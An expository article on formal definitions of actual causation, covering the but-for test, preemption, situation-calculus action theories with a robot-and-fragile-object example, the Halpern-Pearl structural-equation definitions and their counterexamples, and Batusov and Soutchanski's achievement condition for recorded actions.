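# Actual causation in the situation calculus: which of an agent's actions brought about an outcome

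## Actions, outcomes and the but-for question

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that the event brought about. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set it out in 1969, and Raymond Reiter later gave it the form that most researchers now use. A small literature uses the calculus to define actual causation. The problem is to determine, from a record of the actions that took place, which of them caused an outcome that now holds. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, mention a court that has to decide whether a defendant or an accidental fire harmed the victim.

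A robot is in a room with two objects, C, which is fragile, and D, which is sturdy. The robot picks up C and then D. It quenches D, cooling it rapidly to a very low temperature, which makes D fragile. Then it drops D, and D breaks. Most people would say that dropping D caused the breakage. Many would add the quenching, since a sturdy D would have survived the fall, and some would add picking D up, since the robot cannot drop what it does not hold. Hardly anyone would mention picking up C. A definition of actual cause has to produce judgements like these from the record alone, and it also has to give sensible answers in cases where people are less sure.

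### Actual causes and general laws

*The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives "the drought caused the famine" and "drowsy driving causes crashes" as examples of causal claims. The first is about one drought and one famine, and philosophers call this token, singular or actual causation. The second, like "smoking causes cancer", is a general law, usually called type or general causation. A general law can be true without explaining a given case. Smoking causes cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from asbestos.

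In the robot's room, dropping a fragile object breaks it, and quenching an object makes it fragile. The input includes these general laws, which are known in advance, and the record. The output is a verdict on who or what broke D.

### The but-for test

The oldest way to decide whether something caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur without it. The wording goes back to David Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* of 1748, which Hume Texts Online reproduces. Hume first defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then restates this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

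The two definitions differ because a regularity among similar objects is a general law, while the restatement concerns one pair of events and what would have happened without one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) says it is hard to see how Hume could have confused them. Hume never developed the restatement, and few philosophers pursued it until David Lewis did in 1973. For Lewis, when two distinct events have both occurred, the later one *causally depends* on the earlier one if and only if the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. To judge what would have happened, one considers the possible worlds in which the earlier event is missing and looks at the one most like the actual world.

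The but-for test works well on the robot example. Without the drop, D would not have broken. Without the quenching, D would still have been sturdy when it fell and would have survived. D would have broken even if the robot had not picked up C, so that action correctly fails the test. Picking up D is a little harder to judge. Without that action, the robot reaches the quenching holding only C. If it skips the steps it can no longer perform, D survives, and picking up D passes the test. But the record doesn't show that the robot would skip them, so any but-for definition for recorded actions needs a rule for actions that have become impossible.

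What defeats the plain test is *preemption*, a case in which one event brings about an outcome that a second event would otherwise have brought about. Liu and Belle give an example in the robot's own room. The robot picks up C and then picks up D, and the outcome in question is that it holds at least one of them. Without the first action it would still have ended up holding D. Without the second it would still have held C. Neither action passes the test, although the outcome plainly became true when the robot picked up C. (Remove both actions and the outcome does fail, which is a clue that several later definitions follow up.)

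Preemption can also involve an event that never took place. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, by Batusov and Soutchanski, takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin poisons the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies, but a backup would have poisoned the coffee if the assassin had not. Whether the assassin passes the but-for test depends on how we remove the poisoning. If we only delete it from the record, nobody has poisoned the coffee, so the victim lives and the assassin passes. But if we consider what would have happened without it, the backup poisons the coffee and the assassin fails. The two pickups are a harder case in this respect, because the rival action is already in the record and remains there when the other is deleted.

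Nearly everyone judges that the event that took effect first is a cause, though Beckers and Vennekens deny that the assassin's act caused the death. Most researchers have kept the common judgement and tried to repair the but-for test. Lewis counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the outcome. Suppose two shooters aim at a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death does not depend on A's taking aim, since B would otherwise have fired. But it does depend on A's bullet in mid-flight, because by then B has given up. The bullet in turn depends on A's taking aim, so A's taking aim is a cause. This repair needs an intermediate event, and there is none between picking up C and holding C. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different repair, which applies the but-for test while holding selected other facts fixed.

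### Situations are histories

Stating any of this exactly requires a language with terms for actions and their order. In the situation calculus, a *situation* is a finite sequence of actions. People often mistake it for a state of the world, and Reiter complained about this in a 1997 debate that Sandewall collected in *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

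The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, in which no action has yet occurred. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Longer histories come from nesting:

do(drop(D), do(quench(D), do(pickup(D), S₀)))

Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter point out in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents* that one reads the actions from right to left. The shorthand do([pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D)], S₀) gives the same history in the order in which the actions occur. The *narrative* is the recorded sequence under analysis; some papers call it the scenario, trace or history.

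A situation is more than a state, and the difference matters for causation. Suppose the robot picks up D and drops it without quenching it. D is sturdy, so nothing breaks, and the robot's hand is empty again. Every fact is as it was at the start, yet do([pickup(D), drop(D)], S₀) and S₀ are different situations. Under the axioms of the calculus, different action sequences always lead to different situations, so the situations form a tree rooted at S₀, and a narrative is one path up that tree.

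The same action can occur more than once along the path. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, therefore identify a candidate cause by an action and its *time-stamp*, which is its position in the narrative, counting from 0. Suppose the robot picks up D, quenches it, drops it, picks up the broken D and drops it again. There are two candidates, drop(D) at time-stamp 2 and drop(D) at time-stamp 4. This is another case of preemption. Neither drop passes the but-for test, because the other alone would have broken D.

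Reiter counted the branching tree among the strengths of the situation calculus because it suits counterfactual reasoning. The tree contains a branch for every course of events we might compare with the actual one, including all those in which the robot never quenches D. But it has nothing like Lewis's similarity between worlds to pick out the branch that *would* have come about. Batusov and Soutchanski remark that defining a meaningful counterfactual in the situation calculus "appears to be no easy task", and their own definition does not use one.

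### The axioms of the robot's room

A *fluent* is a property or relation whose truth can change when an action occurs. According to *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025), McCarthy borrowed the word from Isaac Newton. A fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so Broken(D, s) means D is broken in situation s. The robot's room has three fluents (Holding, Broken and Fragile) and four actions (pickup, drop, quench and repair).

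Each action has a *precondition axiom*, which uses the predicate Poss to state when the action is possible. The domain below is Liu and Belle's, rewritten from their modal notation into the standard one. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Each axiom holds for every object x, action a and situation s.

- Poss(pickup(x), s) ↔ true
- Poss(drop(x), s) ↔ Holding(x, s)
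- Poss(quench(x), s) ↔ Holding(x, s)
- Poss(repair(x), s) ↔ Holding(x, s) ∧ Broken(x, s)

The robot can always pick up an object, and its hand can hold any number of them. This is an idealisation, because a real robot cannot pick up an object glued to the table. Soutchanski advises ignoring such "minor" qualifications and treating the stated preconditions as complete.

For each fluent, a *successor-state axiom* gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action:

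- Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) ∨ (Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(x))
- Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x, s)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))
- Fragile(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = quench(x) ∨ Fragile(x, s)

All three have the same form. A fluent holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action did not make it false. An object is broken after an action if the action dropped it while it was fragile, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. No action in this domain removes fragility, so a repaired D will break again the next time it is dropped.

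In the initial situation S₀, the robot holds nothing (¬Holding(x, S₀) for every x) and neither object is broken (¬Broken(C, S₀) and ¬Broken(D, S₀)). C is fragile and D is not (Fragile(C, S₀) and ¬Fragile(D, S₀)).

A *basic action theory* consists of these three groups of axioms, axioms stating that differently named actions are different, and the general axioms about the tree of situations. The successor-state axioms are Reiter's answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, picking up C does not make D fragile, and quenching D does not break C. Stating each such fact separately takes about 2 × actions × fluents axioms in the worst case, or 24 for this room. Reiter's method needs one axiom per action and one per fluent, seven in all, plus the axioms about names.

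The saving depends on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, that the axioms list every way an action can make a fluent true or false. A textbook version of the example, in slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), adds a bomb that breaks whatever is next to it when it explodes. The robot's room has no bombs, so if D breaks there, the only explanation the theory allows is that someone dropped it while it was fragile. If a room did contain a bomb and the axioms omitted it, any definition of cause would give wrong verdicts.

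A situation is *executable* if each action in it was possible when it occurred. The sequence pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D) is executable, but quench(D) on its own is not. We have to check executability separately because the successor-state axioms above also give an answer for impossible actions. For example, if we apply the axiom for Broken to drop(C) in S₀, where the robot's hand is empty, C comes out broken simply because it is fragile. Now suppose we test pickup(C) in the narrative pickup(C), drop(C) by deleting it. If we only compute the fluents of what remains, C still breaks, and we wrongly conclude that picking it up made no difference. This problem does not arise in the older version that Lespérance and colleagues use, where each successor-state axiom applies only to possible actions.

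### Working backwards through an action

*Regression* rewrites a question about the situation after an action as an equivalent question about the situation before it. Regressing a fluent through a single action means substituting that action for the variable a in the fluent's successor-state axiom and simplifying. Batusov and Soutchanski write the result of regressing a formula φ through an action α as ρ[φ, α].

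Take the formula "D is broken" and the action drop(D). Substituting into the axiom for Broken gives

Broken(D, do(drop(D), s)) ↔ (drop(D) = drop(D) ∧ Fragile(D, s)) ∨ (Broken(D, s) ∧ drop(D) ≠ repair(D))

Both statements about action names are true, so they drop out, and what remains is

Fragile(D, s) ∨ Broken(D, s)

D is broken after the drop if and only if D was fragile or already broken just before it. Repeating this step for each earlier action turns the question into one about S₀, which can be answered from the initial facts using ordinary logic.

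In the original narrative, the action before the drop is quench(D). Regressing "D is fragile or already broken" through quench(D) gives a formula that is always true, because quenching makes D fragile whatever came before. The narrative therefore ends with D broken. To apply the but-for test to quench(D), we remove it and regress the same formula through the two pickups. The formula doesn't change, because the pickups affect neither fragility nor breakage. It is false at S₀, so without the quenching D would not end up broken.

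The regressed formula does not include holding D, although the robot could not have dropped D without holding it. Holding D is a *precondition* of the drop, which means the drop cannot occur without it. D's fragility is a *context condition*, which means the drop can occur without it but will not break D. Regressing the outcome through an action gives the context conditions, and the preconditions have to come from the action's own axiom. An earlier action can matter to the breakage by securing either kind of condition, as picking up D secured the precondition and quenching D secured the context condition. Batusov and Soutchanski build what they call the achievement causal chain by joining both kinds of condition into one formula at each step back.

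A true regressed formula guarantees that the outcome holds after the action, but the action made it hold only if the outcome was false before. In the narrative where the robot drops D twice, the "already broken" part of the formula is true before the second drop, and that drop changes nothing.

### Why only actions can be causes

Philosophers have proposed many kinds of causes, including events, facts and absences, as when Anna's failure to water her plant kills it. But in the situation calculus, Lespérance and colleagues write, "all changes to the world are the result of named actions", and a fluent keeps its value until an action changes it. Batusov and Soutchanski therefore conclude that the potential causes of an outcome are exactly the actions in the narrative.

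This excludes some things that pass the but-for test. Suppose the robot picks up C and drops it, and C breaks. C would not have broken if it had not been fragile from the start, but its fragility is not a candidate because it is an initial fact that no recorded action produced. The robot's failure to put C down gently is not a candidate either, because omissions are not entries in the narrative.

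The term "action" covers more than what an agent does. Batusov and Soutchanski do not formally distinguish agents' actions from natural events, so a narrative can include both a dropped match and a lightning strike. Reiter's example in the 1997 debate was a dog that eats the sandwich a robot has gone to fetch.

In the same debate, Hayes, one of the inventors of the calculus, objected that it "confuses change with action" and works only for processes that something can act upon. Reiter claimed not to understand the objection, guessed that it concerned processes that evolve over time, and replied that the calculus had a way of handling those. The basic version set out here cannot handle them, because it has no simultaneous or continuous actions. If an iron bracket rusts through over a winter, this version can record only a single event, "the bracket gives way", and cannot identify anything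 that happened during the winter as a cause.

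## Structural equations: the Halpern-Pearl definitions, 2001 to 2016

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their repair of the but-for test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015 and set out all three versions in the 2016 book *Actual Causality*. The versions differ over which facts we may hold fixed during the test, and at what values. All three describe causal influence with *structural equations*, which have long been standard in the social sciences, rather than with actions and situations.

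### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural model describes a case with variables and their values. Factors outside the model fix the values of the *outside* (exogenous) variables. Each *inside* (endogenous) variable has an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. An *outside setting* assigns a value to every outside variable. Halpern and Pearl mostly consider models without feedback, where we can order the inside variables so that each depends only on earlier ones. We can then solve the equations in that order, and the single solution describes what actually happened.

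The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. If the equation is X = Y + 2, then changing Y changes X, but changing X does not change Y. An *intervention* that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with the constant X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. We then solve the equations again, and [X ← x]φ means that φ is true in the new solution. Every model therefore determines what would have happened if X had been x, which the tree of situations alone does not.

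### Two stones and a bottle

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his stone would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not.

Halpern and Pearl's model has five inside variables, each with the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). ST and BT stand for "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws", and the outside setting makes both of them 1. The other three have these equations:

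- SH = ST (Suzy's stone hits if Suzy throws)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's stone hits the intact bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either stone hits it)

The solution is SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test, because setting ST to 0 makes SH = 0, so Billy's stone hits instead (BH = 1) and the bottle still shatters (BS = 1). Billy's throw also fails, because Suzy's stone still hits when BT = 0, so the shattering has no but-for cause.

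But Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and take away Suzy's throw, then SH = 0 and BH = 0, so BS = 0 and the bottle survives. The shattering therefore depends on Suzy's throw when BH is held at 0. It does not depend on Billy's throw in this way, because taking away his throw leaves every other variable at its actual value, and the bottle still shatters whichever of those values we hold fixed.

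### The modified definition

This is the 2015 version, the *modified* Halpern-Pearl definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states it in three clauses. A candidate cause may involve several variables at once, so let X stand for a list of inside variables and x for the list of their values. Let M be the model, u the outside setting and φ the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the solution of M under u. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if:

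- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: there are a set W of inside variables, whose actual values are w, and some other values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If X had been different, and the variables in W had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would have failed.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the bottle story, X is ST, x′ is 0 and W contains only BH. If W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test. Halpern proves that any single event that passes this test is a cause under all three versions, though an event that fails it can also be a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, "Suzy threw and Billy sneezed" would also count as a cause of the shattering.

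The definition can identify a conjunction as the cause. In the earlier example of the robot's two pickups, PC and PD represent picking up C and D, and the equation for holding at least one of them is Held = PC ∨ PD. Neither pickup passes the plain test, because setting its variable to 0 leaves Held true, and holding the other variable at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. Setting both to 0 makes Held false, so the cause is the conjunction PC = 1 ∧ PD = 1. The same analysis applies to a forest fire with two sufficient sources. Halpern calls each conjunct *part of a cause* and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts.

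These conjunctions can be large in elections. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, switching up to seven of A's votes to B would still leave A the winner, but switching eight would make A lose by 9 to 10. Any eight of the 17 votes therefore form a cause, and each of the 17 is part of such a cause.

### The counterexamples behind each revision

In the 2001 version, the variables in W could take any values, including ones they never had. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we suppose that Billy did not throw. But we can equally suppose that Suzy did not throw, and then the shattering depends on Billy's throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a second half to AC2. With the supposed cause at its actual value and W at its imagined values, the outcome must still occur even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test, because the bottle stays whole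 if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we return BH to its actual value of 0.

Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Intuitively, A's loading did not cause the death. But if we imagine that B shoots and C does not, the death depends on the loading and the second half of AC2 is satisfied, so the definition counts the loading as a cause. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore strengthened the second half of AC2. The outcome must now still occur when we impose any subset of the imagined values, not just all of them together. If we impose only "C does not shoot", B does not shoot either and the prisoner lives, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

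More counterexamples followed. Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches agree. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on, and the odd switch seems to have nothing to do with it. Under the 2005 version the odd switch is a cause, because we may imagine that one of the others was also at 1. Jonathan Livengood described an election that A wins by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. We can then imagine that eight of A's voters switched to the new candidate, which leaves A ahead by 9 to 8, so that one of B's voters could force a tie by switching too.

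These cases all depend on values that no variable actually had. Halpern's 2015 definition forbids them. If W and X both keep their actual values, nothing in the model changes and the outcome holds automatically, so the second half of AC2 becomes unnecessary. The loading, the odd switch and B's voters no longer count as causes. The new version is strictly harder to satisfy, since Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones.

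It is also easier to compute, at least in theory. The results below come from Eiter and Lukasiewicz for the 2001 version, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) for the 2005 version, and Halpern for the 2015 version.

| Version | Can a cause be a conjunction? | Complexity of deciding whether X = x is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | No | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
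| 2005 | Yes | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | Yes | Dᴾ-complete (NP-complete if X is one variable) |

NP is the class of problems where we can check a "yes" quickly if we are given the right evidence. For a single variable under the 2015 version, the evidence is the set W and the value x′, and we check it by solving the equations once. For a conjunction, we must also verify that no smaller part of it would do, and in that kind of problem it is a "no" that we can check quickly. Dᴾ combines the two kinds. The earlier versions are a level harder because, even with W in hand, we still have to go through all the selections in the second half of AC2. The 2015 version is easier only by comparison, since no known method is fast on every NP-complete problem. The number of possible sets W doubles with each added variable, though the bottle story has only eight.

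### What the equations leave out

Khan and colleagues, who work in the situation calculus, describe structural models as limited in what they can express. The most awkward case is one where two models match in everything except which actions count as causes. In the example of the robot's two pickups, we can add a variable F for "picking up D filled an empty hand", with F = PD ∧ ¬PC and Held = PC ∨ F. Held has the same value as before for every combination of pickups. But now we can hold F at its actual value of 0 and set PC to 0, which makes Held false. Picking up C is therefore a cause by itself, and picking up D is not part of any cause.

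Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a feature because it shifts the argument to which model is better. They point out that people already argue this way. A lawyer who wants to show that X's shot killed the victim, and Y's did not, presents evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered. A model needs a variable like that, whose value differs according to which event was the actual cause. They admit that the choice of model is partly subjective and that they have no general theory of how to make it. This seems a fair reply for a courtroom, where each side can defend its model. It is less satisfactory for the robot, because the record already shows which pickup came first, yet the modeller has to add a variable for that order by hand.

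The order of events is a complaint of its own. The equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH contains the fact that Suzy's stone arrives first, but nothing in the model represents time. Halpern and Pearl anticipated the charge that SH and BH smuggle in the answer, and offered a second model with a copy of each variable for each moment i:

- Hitᵢ = Throwᵢ ∧ ¬Shatteredᵢ₋₁
- Shatteredᵢ = Shatteredᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hitᵢ

Suzy throws at moment 1, Billy throws at moment 2 and nobody throws at moment 3. No variable records whose stone hit the bottle. Even so, if we hold Hit₂ at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle is whole at moment 3. Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking, but Billy's is not. The equations are the same at every moment, and the second is almost a successor-state axiom.

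Structural equations do not separate events from lasting conditions. In this model, a hit is an event and being shattered is a condition, but both are variables with values. Halpern and Pearl explicitly identify events with propositions. As a result, the bottle's being shattered at moment 1 is a cause of its being shattered at moment 3, alongside Suzy's throw. In the situation calculus, only the throw could be a candidate. The looser rule does have the advantage of allowing omissions as causes, so a doctor's failure to treat Billy on Monday can be a cause of Billy's still being sick on Tuesday.

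Structural models have no objects or quantifiers either. In the robot's room, one axiom for Broken covers every object in every situation, whereas a structural model needs a separate variable for each case. Three fluents, two objects and the five situations in a narrative of four actions require 30 variables, not counting those for the actions. With infinitely many variables, the definition fails. Suppose an outcome holds if infinitely many of X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on are 1, and all of them are 1. Any conjunction large enough to be a cause remains large enough after we drop one member, so AC3 is never satisfied and the outcome has no cause. Halpern and Pearl suggest a weaker AC3 for such cases but say they have little experience with it. In *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic*, Finzi and Lukasiewicz (2003) tried to add objects and explicit actions by translating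 theories from a richer logic into structural models.

Even with well-chosen variables, the equations may also not contain enough information to settle the verdict. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there (perhaps to make the bodyguard look good). The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's act is a cause of survival under all three versions. Yet the act only neutralised a threat that it had provoked.

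Halpern's answer is to rank courses of events by how normal they are. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) introduced the idea, and Halpern developed it with Christopher Hitchcock. The imagined course of events in AC2 counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. An assassin who poisons the coffee when it has no antidote in it contradicts the story, so that comparison doesn't count and the bodyguard is no longer a cause. The 2005 paper used a cruder method for the same purpose, a list of the settings we are allowed to consider. Suppose Billy promises to water Suzy's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. It would also have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it, but a modeller who finds that scenario ridiculous can exclude it. Both methods give the intuitive verdicts, but the modeller has to supply the ranking or the list, and two modellers with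 the same equations may supply different ones.

### Where structural definitions stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Halpern-Pearl definitions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies them to the diagrams engineers use to trace system failures, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version. But rival definitions and counterexamples continue to appear, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which notes that some authors have given up on a single definition and argue for several.

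Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, show that the existing definitions still conflict on two very simple cases. One is the two stones. The other is a switch that sends current through either a left or a right circuit, where a light comes on if either circuit is live:

- Left = Switch
- Right = ¬Switch
- Light = Left ∨ Right

The light is on whatever the position of the switch, so Lee and Bareinboim hold that the position is not a cause. The 2015 definition counts it as one. The switch is at 1, so Right is actually 0, and if we hold Right at 0 and set the switch to 0, the light goes out. Holding a variable at its actual value is also how the definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause. A 2018 definition by Beckers and Vennekens avoids the mistake about the switch, but it also denies that Suzy's throw is a cause.

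Their own definition has three requirements. First, the outcome must fail when we change the supposed cause and set some other variables. We may set those variables to any values, but changing the supposed cause must not affect them, and no smaller set of changes can be enough. Second, there must be a path from cause to outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause. Third, the alternative value of the supposed cause must not meet the first two requirements in the model where that value holds. Flipping the switch fails the first requirement because it changes both circuits, so we may hold neither fixed and the light stays on. Suzy's throw meets the first requirement because we may set BT to 0, and the bottle then survives without her throw. Billy's throw fails the second requirement because the only path from it runs through BH, which is 0 whether or not he throws.

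Lee and Bareinboim also tested a program that checks causes under their definition, using randomly generated models. When each variable had at most three direct influences, the program took a median of less than one second on models with 20 variables. Their programs for three older definitions, including Halpern's, exceeded the ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. Lee and Bareinboim's definition so far covers only single-variable causes.

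It does not remove the dependence on the choice of variables, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that no definition of this kind could. A model of the stone story can leave out the two hits and define the shattering as "Suzy throws, or Billy throws and Suzy doesn't". Given that Billy throws, this equation reduces to "Suzy throws or Suzy doesn't", which is the equation of the switch. Any definition that doesn't count the switch as a cause therefore can't count Suzy's throw as one either. They add that the same structure arises when a backup stands down on seeing the first agent act. This happens in the poisoned coffee case, where most people are sure that the assassin is a cause.

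Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from the purpose of causal claims rather than from such intuitions. For Beckers, causal claims help people learn and communicate the structure of a model. The models are nondeterministic, meaning that an equation may permit several values. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitably simplified model, with some of the influences removed. In the stone story, the simplification removes the influence of BH on BS. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's stone hits, and otherwise it may or may not shatter. Suzy's throw is a cause because without it the bottle *might* have survived. Lee and Bareinboim object that this definition makes the switch a cause, but their objection has force only for someone who trusts the intuition about the switch. Khan and colleagues find it unclear how to express various features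 of action theories in Beckers's nondeterministic models.

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) treats time more directly. Each equation computes a variable's next value from the values one step earlier, and each intervention happens at a stated step. Feedback then causes no problem. For example, a bottle can stay shattered because it was shattered one step earlier. The models can also include the flight times of stones. If Suzy throws at step s with flight time n, and Billy throws at step b with flight time k, the bottle shatters at the earlier of steps s + n and b + k.

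Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, extend these models to uncertain results and define a cause within them. A set of variables having particular values at particular steps is a cause of a later fact if both actually hold, if some change to those values would prevent the fact on every possible course of events, and if no smaller set of changes would do so. This is the but-for test with a minimality clause and no set W. Putting a time on the outcome handles some of the cases that required W. Suppose that both children throw at step 0, and that Suzy's stone takes two steps to reach the bottle and Billy's takes three. Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle's being broken at step 2, because without it the bottle would still have been whole at that step. For the bottle's being broken at step 3, neither throw is a cause by itself, but the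 pair is. Halpern and Pearl had warned in 2005 against relying on timing in this way. In their example, Joe could not drink a favourite chocolate cocktail from the bottle that Tuesday night because it was broken. Joe would have gone without the drink at the same time if Billy alone had thrown, but they still count Suzy's throw as the cause.

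## The first definition for recorded actions, 2007 to 2018

A modeller who uses structural equations has to add the order of events by hand and cannot distinguish an event from a lasting condition. The situation calculus builds in both the order and the distinction, so Hopkins and Pearl rebuilt structural models inside it in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus* (2007). They worked out how to pose counterfactual questions but did not define actual cause. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski published a definition in 2018 without using counterfactuals.

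### Deleting and forcing actions

Hopkins and Pearl compare two stories. In one, a man blows out a candle that has five minutes of wax left, and an hour later the room is dark. In the other, a man sets an alarm clock. His wife would have set it for the same time, but she sees that it is already set, and in the morning it rings. Hopkins and Pearl hold that blowing out the candle did not cause the darkness an hour later, whereas setting the alarm did cause it to ring. Yet the two stories have the same equations apart from the names:

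- Blown = 1, WaxGone = ¬Blown, Dark = Blown ∨ WaxGone
- HeSets = 1, SheSets = ¬HeSets, Rings = HeSets ∨ SheSets

A definition based only on the equations has to treat the stories alike. Hopkins and Pearl trace the difference to the outcomes. Darkness is a lasting condition and ringing is an event, and they think people apply a stricter but-for test to lasting conditions. A definition in the situation calculus could use this distinction, because events are actions and conditions are fluents.

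A basic action theory determines when an action is possible, but not whether it will occur. Hopkins and Pearl therefore add a *potential situation*, which is an ordered list of actions. We go through the list, perform each action that is possible when its turn comes, and skip the others. In their main example, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and a prisoner dies. A rifleman can shoot only after seeing the signal, and the prisoner can die only after being shot. If we delete the signal from the list, we skip everything else and the prisoner lives.

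This gives the but-for test a rule it needed for actions that have become impossible. With this rule, picking up D passes the test in the robot's room.

Hopkins and Pearl also let us *force* an action, which means performing it even if its precondition fails. For example, we can ask what would have happened if the captain had not signalled but the second rifleman had shot anyway. The first rifleman would not have shot, but the prisoner would have died. Hopkins and Pearl use forced actions to reproduce the interventions of structural models.

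Batusov and Soutchanski object that ignoring preconditions leads to contradictions. Their example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The action move(x, y) puts block x on block y and is possible only if nothing is on top of either. The action moveToT(x) puts x back on the table. On(x, y) means that x is on y, and Clear(x) means that nothing is on x. Now suppose we ignore the precondition of move and perform these three actions:

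1. move(A, B). A is on B, so B is no longer clear.
2. move(C, B). This should be impossible because A is in the way. If it happens regardless, the axioms put C on B and leave A there too.
3. moveToT(C). Taking a block off B makes B clear, according to the axiom for Clear. But nobody has moved A, so A is still on B.

At the end, Clear is true of B even though A is on it. This contradiction arises because the axiom for Clear works only if no block ever has two others directly on top of it.

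The objection applies only to tests that force actions, because in Hopkins and Pearl's scheme only forced actions ignore their preconditions. The contradiction therefore arises only if we force C onto B. A plain but-for test never forces anything, but a test in the style of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition would have to, because it removes one event while holding others at their actual values, and removing an action can make later ones impossible. Anyone who tried to finish Hopkins and Pearl's project with such a test would soon run into the problem.

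### The achievement condition

Batusov and Soutchanski begin with a *causal setting* ⟨T, σ, φ⟩, where T is a basic action theory, σ is an executable narrative and φ is the outcome. The outcome may be any formula about a single situation, so "D is broken" is allowed but "D was broken at some point" is not, unless the theory has a fluent that records it.

They then state a principle that they regard as self-evident. If an action turned the outcome from false to true, and no later action in the narrative turned it back, that action is an actual cause. In symbols, action α performed in situation σ′ satisfies the *achievement condition* if

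T ⊨ ¬φ(σ′) ∧ ∀s (do(α, σ′) ⊑ s ⊑ σ → φ(s))

Here T ⊨ means that the axioms entail what follows, ∀s means "for every situation s", → means "if … then", and s ⊑ σ means that s is σ or an earlier stage of it. The action α is the *primary cause* if the outcome is false just before α, true just after it, and true at every later stage up to the end of the narrative. There is never more than one primary cause, because only the last action that changed the outcome from false to true can meet this condition.

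This settles several of the cases in which the but-for test fails. When the robot picks up C and then D, the outcome "it holds at least one of them" becomes true with pickup(C) and stays true, so pickup(C) is the primary cause. When the robot drops the fragile D twice, the primary cause of the breakage is the drop at time-stamp 2, since D was already broken before the drop at time-stamp 4. If the robot had repaired D in between, D would no longer have been broken, and the later drop would have been the primary cause. In each case, we can identify the cause from the recorded actions alone, without imagining a different course of events.

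The candle example is a harder case for the definition. The room became dark when the candle was extinguished and stayed dark, so the extinguishing is the primary cause of the darkness an hour later, the verdict Hopkins and Pearl wanted to avoid. Batusov and Soutchanski separate conditions from events, but they don't apply a stricter test to conditions. Readers who share Hopkins and Pearl's intuition will think this verdict is wrong, though others can reply that the candle was extinguished before the wax could run out.

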